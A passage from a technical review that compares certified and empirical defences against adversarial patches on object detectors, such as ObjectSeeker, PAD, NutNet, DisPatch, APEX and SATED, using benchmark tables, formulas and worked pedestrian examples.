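| VOC, YOLOR (94.3%) | ObjectSeeker, with label | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
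| | ObjectSeeker, without label | 93.2% | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, Swin (93.9%) | ObjectSeeker, with label | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| | ObjectSeeker, without label | 92.9% | 70.8% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| | DetectorGuard | 92.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| COCO, YOLOR (70.3%) | ObjectSeeker, with label | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
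| | ObjectSeeker, without label | 69.8% | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, Swin (69.6%) | ObjectSeeker, with label | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| | ObjectSeeker, without label | 69.2% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| | DetectorGuard | 69.2% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

The last three columns give certified recall. ObjectSeeker beats DetectorGuard in every setting, even when it also has to guarantee the label. Without labels, its recall ranges from slightly under twice DetectorGuard's, for YOLOR and an over-patch on VOC, to six times, for the same detector and patch position on COCO. With labels, its AP on clean images is only 0.7 to 1.4 points lower than the undefended detector's. DetectorGuard also raised a false alarm on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images, whereas ObjectSeeker has no alarm.

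DetectorGuard's figures here are higher than in Xiang and Mittal's original paper, even though the patch is larger. The two evaluations used different detectors, image samples and definitions of a far-patch, so the rerun is the better baseline for judging ObjectSeeker.

YOLOR detects 80% of VOC objects on clean images, but ObjectSeeker certifies only 58.9% even against a far-patch, when each object appears in full in at least one patch-free copy. The higher confidence threshold for masked boxes probably explains much of this gap. Lowering that threshold certifies more objects but also adds false boxes on clean images. The detector may also assign lower confidence to an object when the mask removes much of its surroundings.

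The over-patch column matters most for an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, because Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same against over-patches as against all possible positions. With labels, the guarantee against such an attacker therefore covers 18.0% to 22.5% of VOC objects and 11.7% to 15.5% of COCO objects, which leaves most objects uncertified. The abstract's "2-6×" describes the improvement over DetectorGuard.

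Small objects explain part of the low recall on COCO, where 47.2% of objects are smaller in area than the patch. But even if every certified object came from the other 52.8%, the best result would cover less than a third of them. On VOC, only 9.7% of objects are smaller than the patch, so size alone can't explain why about four in five fail. Many larger objects must fail because the detector doesn't recognise the visible part or isn't confident enough about it.

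### Lines, thresholds and larger patches

Xiang and colleagues also varied the defence's settings, using YOLOR on VOC. More lines raise certified recall because the mask can stop closer to the patch and leave more of the object visible. Beyond 30 lines per axis, the gain is very small. More lines also produce more duplicates that the filter may fail to remove, but this lowers clean AP by less than half a point.

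With a lower $\tau$, the filter removes more duplicates and clean AP improves, but the guarantee becomes weaker. In the worked example, reducing $\tau$ from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.24 to 0.20. Lowering $\tau$ reduces certified recall much more when the certificate requires more than a minimal overlap. With $T = 0.2$, certified recall fell drastically at small values of $\tau$.

As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed against far-patches and close-patches, which don't touch the object. A patch beside an object can grow away from it, so the same line still separates the two. Against over-patches, certified recall declined gradually as the patch covered more of the object.

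The results also held for long, narrow patches. Across nine rectangles of equal area, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, certified recall stayed between 58.8% and 58.9% against a far-patch and between 46.6% and 46.7% against a close-patch. Against an over-patch it ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%. ObjectSeeker used the same masks for all nine shapes, whereas PatchCleanser needs extra masks to cover different shapes.

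Fixed masks are particularly useful on the road. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) notes that a patch may take up more of the image as the vehicle approaches. When the distance halves, a patch on a pedestrian's shirt covers about four times as many pixels. The pedestrian also becomes larger in the image, so the patch still hides roughly the same share of the person, and ObjectSeeker needs no new masks as the car gets closer.

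### Who needs to know the patch size

The deployed ObjectSeeker defence needs the image, a detector, the number of lines and a few thresholds. It doesn't enumerate patch locations or need to know the patch's size, shape or position. Descriptions of ObjectSeeker often confuse this defence with the test that certifies it. Zheng and colleagues, for example, write that ObjectSeeker exhaustively enumerates possible patch locations, and they suggest relaxing assumptions about the number or size of patches.

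Only the certification test iterates over possible patch positions. It must assume a patch size because no defence can guarantee anything against a patch that may cover the entire object. If a car encounters a patch larger than the one in the test, ObjectSeeker runs the same way and may still detect a pedestrian, but the published certified recall no longer applies.

The deployed version assumes that there is only one patch. If a pedestrian stands between two patches, blanking one side of a single line cannot remove both patches without also hiding the pedestrian. *PAD* (2024), which proposes an empirical defence, also identifies multiple patches as a case where ObjectSeeker's assumption fails.

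Xiang and colleagues tried a version for two patches that combines every mask with every other. For the pedestrian between two patches, it can blank everything to the left of one line and everything to the right of another. Their 40 masks give 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations, although many are duplicates or leave the whole image blank. Three patches would require up to 64,000 combinations, so the amount of computation does grow exponentially with the number of patches, as Zheng and colleagues say.

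The trial used 200 VOC images and two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Clean AP was 94.4%, the same as without the defence. Certified recall was 51.7% against far-patches, 24.6% against close-patches and 5.1% against over-patches. Because a single image can have more than 100 billion possible pairs of patch positions, the researchers checked only one in 2,500. An object counts as certified only if it passes at every pair of positions, so checking a sample can only overstate certified recall. Even for these 200 images, the true figure against over-patches may be lower than 5.1%.

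### When any overlap counts as a detection

With $T = 0$, a box that covers only the top of a pedestrian's head counts as a successful detection. The researchers think $T = 0$ may be enough for recognising traffic signs or counting objects, but suggest a higher threshold for a robot that has to steer around large obstacles.

They therefore also averaged certified recall over different values of $T$, again with YOLOR on VOC. The average was 34.5% for a far-patch, 25.7% for a close-patch and 4.35% for an over-patch. The formula can never give a bound above $\tau$, so even a perfect masked box has a bound of only 0.6, and certified recall is zero for every $T$ from 0.6 upwards. If the far-patch result stayed at 58.9% up to that point, its average would be 0.6 × 58.9 = 35.3%. The actual 34.5% is almost as high, so nearly all objects that pass at $T = 0$ also pass at much stricter thresholds.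 The same calculation for an over-patch gives 10.8%, more than twice the actual average, so the over-patch guarantee depends heavily on counting small overlaps.

Because IoA doesn't penalise oversized boxes, an attacker might also make the detector report one "person" box around the entire image. That box would cover every masked "person" box, so the filter would remove them all. Each pedestrian would still count as detected, although the output would no longer show where anyone is. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that an alarm defence such as DetectorGuard could meet the same definition by returning an image-sized box for every class whenever it raised an alarm. By the IoA standard alone, ObjectSeeker therefore guarantees no more than an alarm would. In practice, its boxes are more useful than an alarm because they can locate the object when the attacker doesn't fill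 the image with large boxes.

Guaranteeing labels solves one of DetectorGuard's problems. If a patch hides a pedestrian in front of a parked car, the car's box can't remove the pedestrian's masked boxes because the labels differ. This doesn't help when two people stand close together, since they share a label. If an adult's box covers more than 60% of each masked box for a child in front, ObjectSeeker removes the child's boxes and returns only the adult's. The child still counts as detected because the adult's box overlaps the child.

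A version in the paper's appendix addresses oversized boxes by using IoU. It separates masked boxes close to the edge of a mask, which may show only part of an object, from those well away from it. For the latter, a base box or a more confident masked box can remove a masked box only if their IoU exceeds 0.8. Let $A$ be the area of the true box outside the masked box, $B$ the area they share, and $C$ the area of the masked box outside the true one. Any box that replaces the masked box then has an IoU with the true box of more than

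$$\frac{\tau B - (1 - \tau)C}{A + B + C}$$

with $\tau = 0.8$. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a masked box of the same size shifted sideways by 4 pixels gives a bound of 0.64 and passes a requirement of 0.5. A shift of 10 pixels gives 0.44 and fails, although the masked box itself has an IoU of 0.6.

Against a far-patch, this version certified well-placed boxes, with an IoU above 0.5, for 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects with YOLOR, and for 34.9% and 28.6% with Swin. Clean AP was within two points of that of the undefended detectors. Xiang and colleagues give no IoU results for close-patches or over-patches, which they describe as significantly harder. For a pedestrian wearing the patch, the defence still guarantees only IoA.

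ObjectSeeker doesn't protect against appearing attacks either. It keeps every base box, so if a patch makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, that box stays in the output. The masked images may give the attacker more opportunities, since the detector can report a false object in a masked copy where the patch is visible, even if it doesn't in the original. The higher confidence threshold for masked boxes makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. As with DetectorGuard, the researchers suggest checking each box with a classifier but don't test this.

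### Certified detection since ObjectSeeker

Xiang and colleagues' survey from early 2023 covered 17 certified defences against patches, but only DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker protected object detectors. ObjectSeeker was still one of the two certified defences in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison. Researchers have since published other certified methods for detectors, but these address different kinds of attack, and none appears to have improved on ObjectSeeker's certified recall against patches.

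Much of this work concerns changes to the whole image that stay within a fixed limit. *VerifIoU* (2024) examines whether a detector still draws a tight box around a single object, such as a runway seen from an approaching aircraft, when the image changes in ways that experts consider plausible. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a later runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar, based on YOLOv2, whose proof covers images of 128 by 128 pixels in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. It also describes median smoothing, which can guarantee both box coordinates and class labels if the total change to the image is small enough. These guarantees can be more precise about the box than ObjectSeeker's, but a patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and can easily exceed the limits.

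Proofs that follow a change through every layer of a network are also difficult to scale up. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a test based on YOLOv2, in which a verification program had to prove that at least one box would still identify the object after a bounded change to the image. To simplify the task, the team that proposed the test replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. The images measured only 52 by 52 pixels, smaller than the 62-pixel patch in the ObjectSeeker example. ObjectSeeker avoids this difficulty because its proof depends only on the boxes that the detector returns for patch-free images, not on the network's internal calculations.

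*COMMIT* (2024) extends certification to systems that combine camera and lidar, which makes it more relevant to cars. It adds random noise to both inputs, takes the median of the resulting detections, and derives guarantees for whether the system finds an object and how closely the box fits it. The guarantees apply only to transformations of the scene within a given range of strength, so they don't cover a printed patch with arbitrary content.

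The term "certified detection" can also be misleading. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it for methods that detect an attack on an image classifier. *MRCert* uses it in the same sense, for a defence that raises a warning if the label of any masked copy differs from that of the original image. Both papers advance patch certification for class labels, so neither guarantees that an object detector will return a box for a pedestrian.

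## Finding the patch and masking only that

ObjectSeeker's masks blank out a large part of the street along with the patch. Many empirical defences instead search for the patch and mask only that, which also lets them handle several patches at once.

Most of these defences follow the same steps. They score each pixel or region of the attacked image $x'$ for how suspicious it looks and mark everything above a threshold. This gives a mask $m$ with a 0 at every suspected pixel and a 1 elsewhere. They then replace the suspected pixels with a filling $f$, which may be plain black, and run the ordinary detector on

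$$\hat{x} = x' \odot m + f \odot (1 - m)$$

The mask $m$ is calculated from the patched image $x'$, whereas ObjectSeeker's masks are fixed. An attacker can therefore influence what else the mask removes from the image, even when the mask covers the whole patch.

### Training a network to outline patches

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network called the segmenter to outline patches. For each pixel in an image, it outputs the probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. Pixels above 0.5 form a first, rough mask. To create the training data, the researchers attacked a Faster R-CNN detector, producing 55,000 images with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. They had placed the patches themselves, so they knew the correct mask for every image.

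A segmenter trained only on such images recognises existing patches, but an attacker can design a new one that it misses. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the segmenter further on patches designed to fool it. This training doesn't involve the detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

The rough mask may still have gaps, which a second step called shape completion tries to close. It assumes that the patch is a square with sides of $s$ pixels. Let $\hat{P}$ be the set of pixels that the segmenter marked, and let $d(\hat{P}, Q)$ be the number of pixels that belong to either $\hat{P}$ or a square $Q$ but not to both. Shape completion checks every possible square of that size and masks all those for which

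$$\frac{d(\hat{P}, Q)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

The threshold $\gamma$ sets how much error the method tolerates. If the true patch is within this threshold, it is one of the masked squares, so the final mask covers all of it.

Suppose a pedestrian wears a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and the segmenter misses a strip 9 pixels wide along its right edge. The rough mask and the true patch differ by 900 pixels, or 9% of the patch. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the true patch qualifies, and so does every other square of that size that contains the marked area. The final mask covers all of these squares, because the missing strip could have been on either side. It is 109 pixels wide and 100 high, and hides the whole patch plus 9 columns of the pedestrian to the left of it.

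In practice, the defender knows neither the size of the patch nor the right value of $\gamma$. For COCO, Liu and colleagues tried squares 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels wide. They started with $\gamma = 0.1$ and raised it to 0.37, 0.56 and so on until at least one square qualified. This search weakens the guarantee. Suppose the segmenter marks only a 75-by-75-pixel block in one corner of a 100-by-100 patch. A 75-pixel square matches the block exactly, so the search stops at $\gamma = 0.1$. The true patch differs from the block by 44% of the patch's area and would only have qualified at 0.56. The final mask extends just 3 pixels beyond the block and leaves an L-shaped strip 22 pixels wide exposed. The strip makes up 39% of the patch, about as many pixels as a 62-by-62 patch.

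The exposed strip may not be enough to hide the pedestrian, but the attacker's pixels now reach the detector. The guarantee holds only if the segmenter's error is below the value of $\gamma$ at which the search stops. A car can't check this without the patch's true location, which it doesn't have.

Liu and colleagues measured what each step contributes when the attacker knows the defence. With a 100-pixel patch on COCO images, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 14.4% without a defence and 18.7% with a segmenter trained only on the prepared images. Most of the gain came from also training the segmenter on patches aimed at it, which raised mAP to 40.5%. Shape completion raised it further to 44.0%. On clean images, mAP was 49.0% with and without the defence. Liu and colleagues also trained a segmenter on photographs of printed patches and tested it on 138 others. The detector reported the attacker's chosen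 object in 11 of them without the defence and in 3 with it.

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, trained a masking network without showing it any correct masks. Their MaskNet outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the defence multiplies the pixel by that value. During training, an attack designs a patch $p$ against MaskNet and the detector together, and MaskNet then adjusts its weights $\xi$ to reduce the detector's error:

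$$\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{p}\ L\bigl(D(x' \odot g(x'; \xi)),\, y\bigr)\right]$$

Here $g$ is MaskNet, $D$ is the detector, $y$ is the set of true boxes, and $L$ is the detector's error. MaskNet therefore learns which pixels to mask to reduce that error.

On INRIA Person, a collection of photographs of people, an attack with a patch on every person reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 87.4% to 0.0%. With MaskNet it was 88.3%, but this probably overstates the protection, because the researchers also retrained the detector on images in which the patch always sat at the middle of a person. The defended detector scored 87.8% on clean images but 92.2% when each person carried a patch of random noise, which suggests it had learned to treat a masked area as a sign of a person. A black square is easy to recognise in a photograph, although Chiang and colleagues argue that a masked patch can't serve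 as a clue because it contains only zeros. When they left the detector's weights fixed, the gap between the clean and random-noise scores shrank from 4.4 points to 1.7.

MaskNet sometimes left part of a patch uncovered. In other images it covered so much of the scene that the detector missed people near the edge. Its masks also occasionally caused the detector to report a person where there was none.

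PatchZero likewise trains a network to mark patch pixels, but it paints over them with the average pixel colour. All three defences need attacked images for training and may miss patches unlike the ones in those images. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested Segment and Complete on patches that look like flowers. The defence covered at least half of the patch in only 4.1% of cases.

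### Searching for unusual texture and content

Other defences avoid training on attacks by looking for properties that most patches share. Jedi, published in 2023, uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels in a small window are. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels that fall into brightness range $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If brightness is divided into 16 ranges, an image window showing only evenly grey wall has an entropy of 0, and one whose pixels are spread equally over all 16 ranges has an entropy of 4. Jedi marks the windows with unusually high entropy, then extends the marks to the rest of the patch using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Finally, it fills in the marked area from its surroundings.

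Leaves, gravel and lettering can have high entropy too, so Jedi may mask them by mistake. An attacker can also make a patch smoother to evade detection. Chiang and colleagues tested this on local gradient smoothing, an older defence that looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. On INRIA Person, YOLOv3 with this defence reached 73.3% mAP against ordinary patches and 58.5% against patches trained to be smooth. Without the defence, both kinds of patch reduced its mAP to below 2%.

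PAD, which also needs no training on patches, combines two clues. One is that a patch usually has little to do with what surrounds it. PAD measures this by the mutual information between neighbouring windows $A$ and $B$:

$$I(A, B) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v) \log \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here $p(u,v)$ is the share of positions at which $A$ has brightness $u$ and $B$ has brightness $v$. If the two windows are unrelated, $p(u,v)$ equals $p(u)\,p(v)$ and the sum is zero. The sum is usually higher for two neighbouring pieces of the same brick wall than for a piece of wall and a piece of patch.

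PAD's other clue is how much each region changes when the image is saved again as a JPEG, since an inserted region often changes by a different amount from the rest of the image. This clue should be weaker for a printed patch, because the camera compresses the patch together with everything else. PAD combines both clues into one map of suspicious areas, then uses Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, to turn those areas into precise masks. PAD's typical mistake is to mask a face, a poster or a shop window, all of which can differ sharply from their surroundings.

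NutNet (2024) divides the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild ordinary image content. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar content badly, so NutNet masks the blocks with a large reconstruction error. A patch that resembles an everyday object can go undetected. In Jing and colleagues' tests, NutNet found 85.4% of the flower patches but only 7.7% of another kind.

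Z-mask looks inside the detector's own network. A patch often produces unusually strong activations there, as PatchGuard's researchers had also observed in classifiers. Z-mask expresses each activation $a$ as a distance from its usual mean $\mu$, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

One method masks the pixels that correspond to groups of high activation values. The defender needs ordinary images to establish which values are usual, and the method can fail if a patch misleads the detector without causing extreme activations.

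### What to put in the hole

The simplest way to mask a patch is to fill it with black, as PAD does and as Segment and Complete does. But a detector can mistake a black shape for an object. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences against appearing attacks, using photographs of printed patches. In its example images, PAD located the patches and blacked them out, but Faster R-CNN and SSD still reported objects there. Segment and Complete raised the share of photographs in which SSD reported a false object at the patch from 31.5% to 43.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest training the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks, but this would mean retraining it.

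PatchZero fills the masked region with the average colour, which is less conspicuous. Many networks also subtract the average colour from every image before processing it, so the filled region enters the network as zeros. The fill still leaves a flat shape with sharp edges.

Inpainting avoids the sharp edges by extending the surroundings into the masked area. Older methods use equations to continue nearby lines and colours, while newer ones use a generative model that has learned what typical scenes look like. Jing and colleagues compared three ways of filling the masked area, keeping the rest of their defence the same. Averaged over five kinds of patch, YOLOv8's mAP was 82.0% with black, 83.3% with inpainting based on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, and 89.4% with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Despite its higher average, the Navier-Stokes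 method did worse than black on three of the five patches.

Inpainting also makes an accurate mask more important. If a strip of the patch remains at the edge of the hole, inpainting may extend the attacker's pattern into the hole.

Realistic filling can also hide masking mistakes on the road. If the mask covers an entire pedestrian, the inpainting model may fill the gap with pavement. The detector then finds no one, and someone who later checks the processed image can't see that a person was there.

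### DisPatch redraws the whole image

Ma and colleagues' defence, DisPatch, starts by redrawing the whole image. It shrinks the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells, each 16 pixels wide. It erases the white cells and has a diffusion model fill them in from the black ones. Then it returns to the original image and redraws the black cells from the white ones. It combines the two sets of redrawn cells into a complete picture. None of the patch's original pixels remain in this picture, although the model could still use parts of the patch as context when filling in cells.

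The redrawn picture isn't accurate enough to use on its own, so DisPatch compares it with the original $I$. For each pixel, it calculates the colour difference

$$D_{ij} = \lVert I_{ij} - \tilde{I}_{ij} \rVert_2$$

where $\tilde{I}$ is the redrawn picture. It smooths these differences and sorts the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes. It then replaces the pixels that changed a lot and keeps the original ones everywhere else. The idea is that the model can predict a stretch of road or a coat from the neighbouring cells, but not an adversarial pattern.

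DisPatch needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images as the detector, but no examples of patches. Across three detectors and three kinds of hiding attack on INRIA Person, average mAP was 68.6% without a defence, 87.2% with PAD and 89.3% with DisPatch. DisPatch was less successful against appearing attacks, which worked in 24.8% of photographs, compared with 42.4% without a defence.

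The researchers also filmed a person wearing a printed patch. Without a defence, the patch hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the light, compared with 17% to 26% with DisPatch. The researchers counted the wearer as hidden unless the detector's confidence exceeded 0.9. At the more common threshold of 0.5, the undefended detector might also have found the wearer in more frames.

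Because the method always sorts pixels into two groups, it replaces part of every image, even those without a patch. Ma and colleagues consider this harmless because the replacement is a realistic version of the same region. On their clean test images, mAP rose from 93.9% to 95.1%, but average recall fell from 71.8% to 70.5%.

Small objects are a greater concern. If a pedestrian fits inside one cell, the neighbouring cells show no part of that person, so the diffusion model is likely to fill the cell with background. This changes the pedestrian's pixels a lot, and because DisPatch recognises patches by such large changes, it may replace the pedestrian with the background. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each cell would cover 60 by 34 pixels, enough to contain a distant pedestrian.

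Smaller cells don't solve the problem. A 64 by 64 checkerboard left the model with too little context, and YOLOv3's mAP against the patch of Thys and colleagues fell from 90.3% to 74.7%. The larger cells of a 16 by 16 checkerboard visibly damaged a person's head and feet in one example.

Segment and Recover (2025) is another defence that locates the patch and then reconstructs the pixels it covers. It doesn't require training an additional model, and it is designed for moving scenes, where a patch changes in size, position and angle from frame to frame.

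### APEX searches around possible people

A small patch hardly affects statistics calculated over a whole image. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 0.05% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, but 4% of a 100 by 250 pixel section around a pedestrian. APEX (Wang, Ni and colleagues, *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, USENIX Security 2026) therefore searches only the areas where the detector finds at least faint signs of an object.

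To find these areas, it lowers the detector's confidence threshold to 0.1. A hiding attack usually pushes a person's score below 0.5 but not all the way to zero, so a weak box often remains. APEX merges overlapping boxes, cuts out the corresponding sections of the image, and examines each one in these steps:

- It blurs the section and measures the mutual information between neighbouring blocks. Blurring weakens natural texture more than the strong colours of a patch. APEX also takes the local entropy into account, so that plain and busy backgrounds don't need separate thresholds.
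- It makes a second map of places where the direction or strength of edges changes abruptly. This helps with patches whose colours match the background.
- It averages the two maps and marks the most suspicious 15% of pixels.
- It outlines objects with Segment Anything and treats an object as a patch if more than 70% of its area is marked.
- It enlarges the resulting mask slightly and fills it with LaMa, an inpainting model that continues the structure of the surroundings. The researchers preferred it to a diffusion model because it is faster and less likely to invent content.

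APEX needs no training on patches. Both of its maps contribute to its accuracy. Against the patch from Thys and colleagues, it located 82.4% of patches with both maps and 61.9% without the blurred map. Removing the edge map raised its false positive rate from 5.6% to 24.0%.

With YOLOv3, APEX did only slightly better than PAD against that patch, with 90.2% mAP compared with 88.2%. Its advantage was larger against one type of patch that resembles natural objects, where mAP was 15.7% without a defence, 60.2% with PAD and 76.8% with APEX.

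The design has two weak points. The first is that APEX relies on the detector's boxes to decide where to search. If the detector returns no box for a person even at a threshold of 0.1, APEX doesn't search there. At this threshold, YOLOv3 found 96.8% of the people in INRIA Person but only 80.9% of those in COCO. APEX may also miss a patch on a wall some distance from the person it hides, because the patch lies outside the searched area. The second weak point is the 15% rule, which marks suspicious pixels in every section, whether or not the section contains a patch, so only the later steps can prevent APEX from masking something harmless.

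APEX also has trouble in very low light and with patches shaped like the object the detector is looking for. In tests with a printed patch, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time on striped clothing and 7.0% on checked clothing, compared with 1.9% in the standard hallway test.

### When the mask covers something harmless

A defence can score well in detection tests while masking much of the scene, as long as it leaves the tested objects recognisable. Jing and colleagues therefore measured the masks directly, calculating what share of the masked pixels were harmless. They also counted the images in which the harmless masked pixels amounted to more than 10% of the correctly masked ones, which they treated as a noticeable error. Jing and Wang had also helped develop PAD, one of the defences they criticise.

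The table shows their results for the flower patches on INRIA Person and for noise-like patches on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. SATED is the researchers' own defence. A patch counts as found if the mask covers at least half of it. On Cityscapes, every method found all the patches.

| Defence | Flower patches found | Harmless share of mask, flower patches | Images with noticeable error, flower patches | Harmless share of mask, Cityscapes | Images with noticeable error, Cityscapes |
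|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 10.4% | 33.2% |
| Jedi | 5.2% | 80.1% | 14.6% | 80.6% | 99.8% |
| PAD | 55.2% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 98.2% |
| NutNet | 85.4% | 63.6% | 99.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| SATED | 84.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Jedi's low error rate on the flower images is misleading because it masked nothing in most of them. On street scenes, Jedi, PAD and NutNet masked harmless areas in nearly every image, and these areas made up most of what they masked.

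These errors can outweigh the benefit of the defence. Jing and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as a class such as road, car or person, on the attacked street scenes. They scored it by the average IoU between its regions and the true ones. With a patch of 150 by 300 pixels, the score was 55.4% without a defence, 55.5% with PAD, 52.3% with NutNet and 51.7% with Jedi. Jedi and NutNet lowered the score even though they had found every patch. When the patch was four times as large, all the defences improved the score, since there was more damage to undo.

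Detectors can have the same problem. NutNet found most of the flower patches, but adding it lowered the mAP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 90.8% to 77.8%. It also lowered DETR's mAP on clean images from 94.8% to 90.8%. The other defences changed clean mAP very little, but the test only counted people, so masking a traffic sign wouldn't have affected the score. The measurements of the masks come from attacked images, so they don't show how often these defences mask something in an ordinary scene.

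Ma and colleagues found a more favourable result for NutNet. When they compared harmless regions before and after each defence, NutNet changed them less than PAD or DisPatch did. Both findings can be true, because a mask may consist mostly of errors and still cover only a small part of a large image, though for a car the location of the masked area matters more than its size.

APEX's developers tested PAD, Jedi and APEX against printed patches. With YOLOv5 at one metre, the attack succeeded 27.2% of the time without a defence, 16.1% with PAD, 3.3% with Jedi and 2.7% with APEX. The developers attribute PAD's weaker result to misplaced masks, which sometimes covered parts of the person's body.

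A small error in the first step can also grow into a mask that hides a whole person. Suppose nobody is attacking the car, and a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 high is wearing a checked jacket. The jacket is 35 pixels high, with 15 pixels of head above and 30 of legs below. If Segment and Complete's segmenter mistakes the jacket for a patch, it marks 1,050 pixels. Shape completion then looks for a matching square. The closest fit, a 50-pixel square around the jacket, differs from the marked area by 1,450 pixels, or 58% of the square. No square therefore qualifies at a $\gamma$ of 0.1, 0.37 or 0.56, and the search continues to 0.69.

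At that value, 50-pixel squares qualify in many positions around the jacket, and the method masks them all. Together they extend 19 pixels above and below the jacket and 23 pixels to either side, covering the head, the jacket and most of the legs. Only the lowest 11 pixels of the pedestrian remain visible. The detector will probably miss this person, although it might have detected them easily without the defence. If the segmenter makes the same mistake in every frame, the tracker eventually drops the pedestrian too.

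Jing and colleagues attribute most such errors to a failure to understand the scene. Their defence, SATED, gives the image and a description of typical patches to a multimodal language model, which can process both pictures and text. The model lists suspicious regions, then checks whether each one is related to its surroundings. It can remove a face from the list because it belongs to a body, or a display because it belongs in a shop window. Segment Anything outlines the remaining regions, and a diffusion model paints over them following the language model's written instructions.

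SATED needs no training on patches, and its masks were by far the most accurate in the comparison. The check against the surroundings helped, though less than the overall results might suggest. It reduced the share of the mask covering harmless areas from 6.7% to 2.5% for one kind of patch, but only from 4.4% to 3.7% for another. SATED also missed about a third of the patches of the second kind. Its approach suits a colourful shape that seems to float in front of a coat, but a patch that looks like a T-shirt print or a sticker on a sign would be harder to tell from ordinary things on a street.

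## How the defences fare in common tests and against informed attackers

Developers of patch defences usually choose their own patches, detectors and thresholds, so readers can't compare the published figures directly. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested eleven defences, nine empirical and two certified, under the same conditions. They used 94 patches from 13 attack methods, aimed at 11 detectors. Eight methods supplied a patch for every detector, and the other five for only one or two. The collection has 1,000 images per patch, or 94,000 in total, each 416 by 416 pixels. Nearly all the images involve patches meant to hide people from the detector.

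### Mean scores and worst cases

In the hiding tests, every person in the image carries the patch. The attacker has trained it on the detector under test but not on the defence, and the same pattern has to work in every image.

This section introduces three more defences. Adversarial YOLO adds "patch" to the classes that a detector recognises. NAPGuard is a separate detector that draws boxes around patches, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find a patch and paint over it. The table gives AP@0.5 for detecting people, and the worst case is the lowest score for any attack on any detector.

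| Defence | Clean images | Mean under attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70% | 30.74% | not reported |
| NutNet | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | 92.68% | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| Adversarial YOLO | 92.69% | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| Segment and Complete | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Jedi | 87.86% | 58.85% | 18.96% |
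| Z-mask | 90.99% | 56.71% | 6.43% |
| DIFFender | 86.55% | 56.23% | 11.98% |

The top three defences have almost the same mean score, but their worst cases differ by up to 15 points. PAD's lowest score came from one attack on the CenterNet detector, where it averaged 69.03%. An attacker can choose the patch, so the worst case for the detector in the car matters more than the mean.

NutNet's lead also depends on the detector. Without a defence, YOLOv7 withstood the patches better than any other model, with a mean AP of 65.14%. Adding NutNet lowered that to 63.66%, because its mistakes reduced AP by more than its handling of the patches raised it. NutNet also lowered YOLOv7's AP on clean images from 95.58% to 87.20%.

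In a smaller test of appearing attacks, Zheng and colleagues used one patch, made for YOLOv2, that is detected as a person. PAD and NutNet reduced the AP of these phantom people to zero on all six detectors tested. Segment and Complete raised it on SSD from 2.99% to 7.01%.

The researchers then printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone. The attacks weakened as the distance grew to nine metres, with AP rising from about 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches. The trial has 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light.

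### Finding the patch is not the same as saving the person

Some earlier evaluations graded a defence only by how accurately it located the patch. In the benchmark, NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, let the fewest attacks succeed. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, Segment and Complete's masks and NutNet's masks both had an IoU of 21% with the true patch, but AP was 52.37% with Segment and Complete and 72.32% with NutNet.

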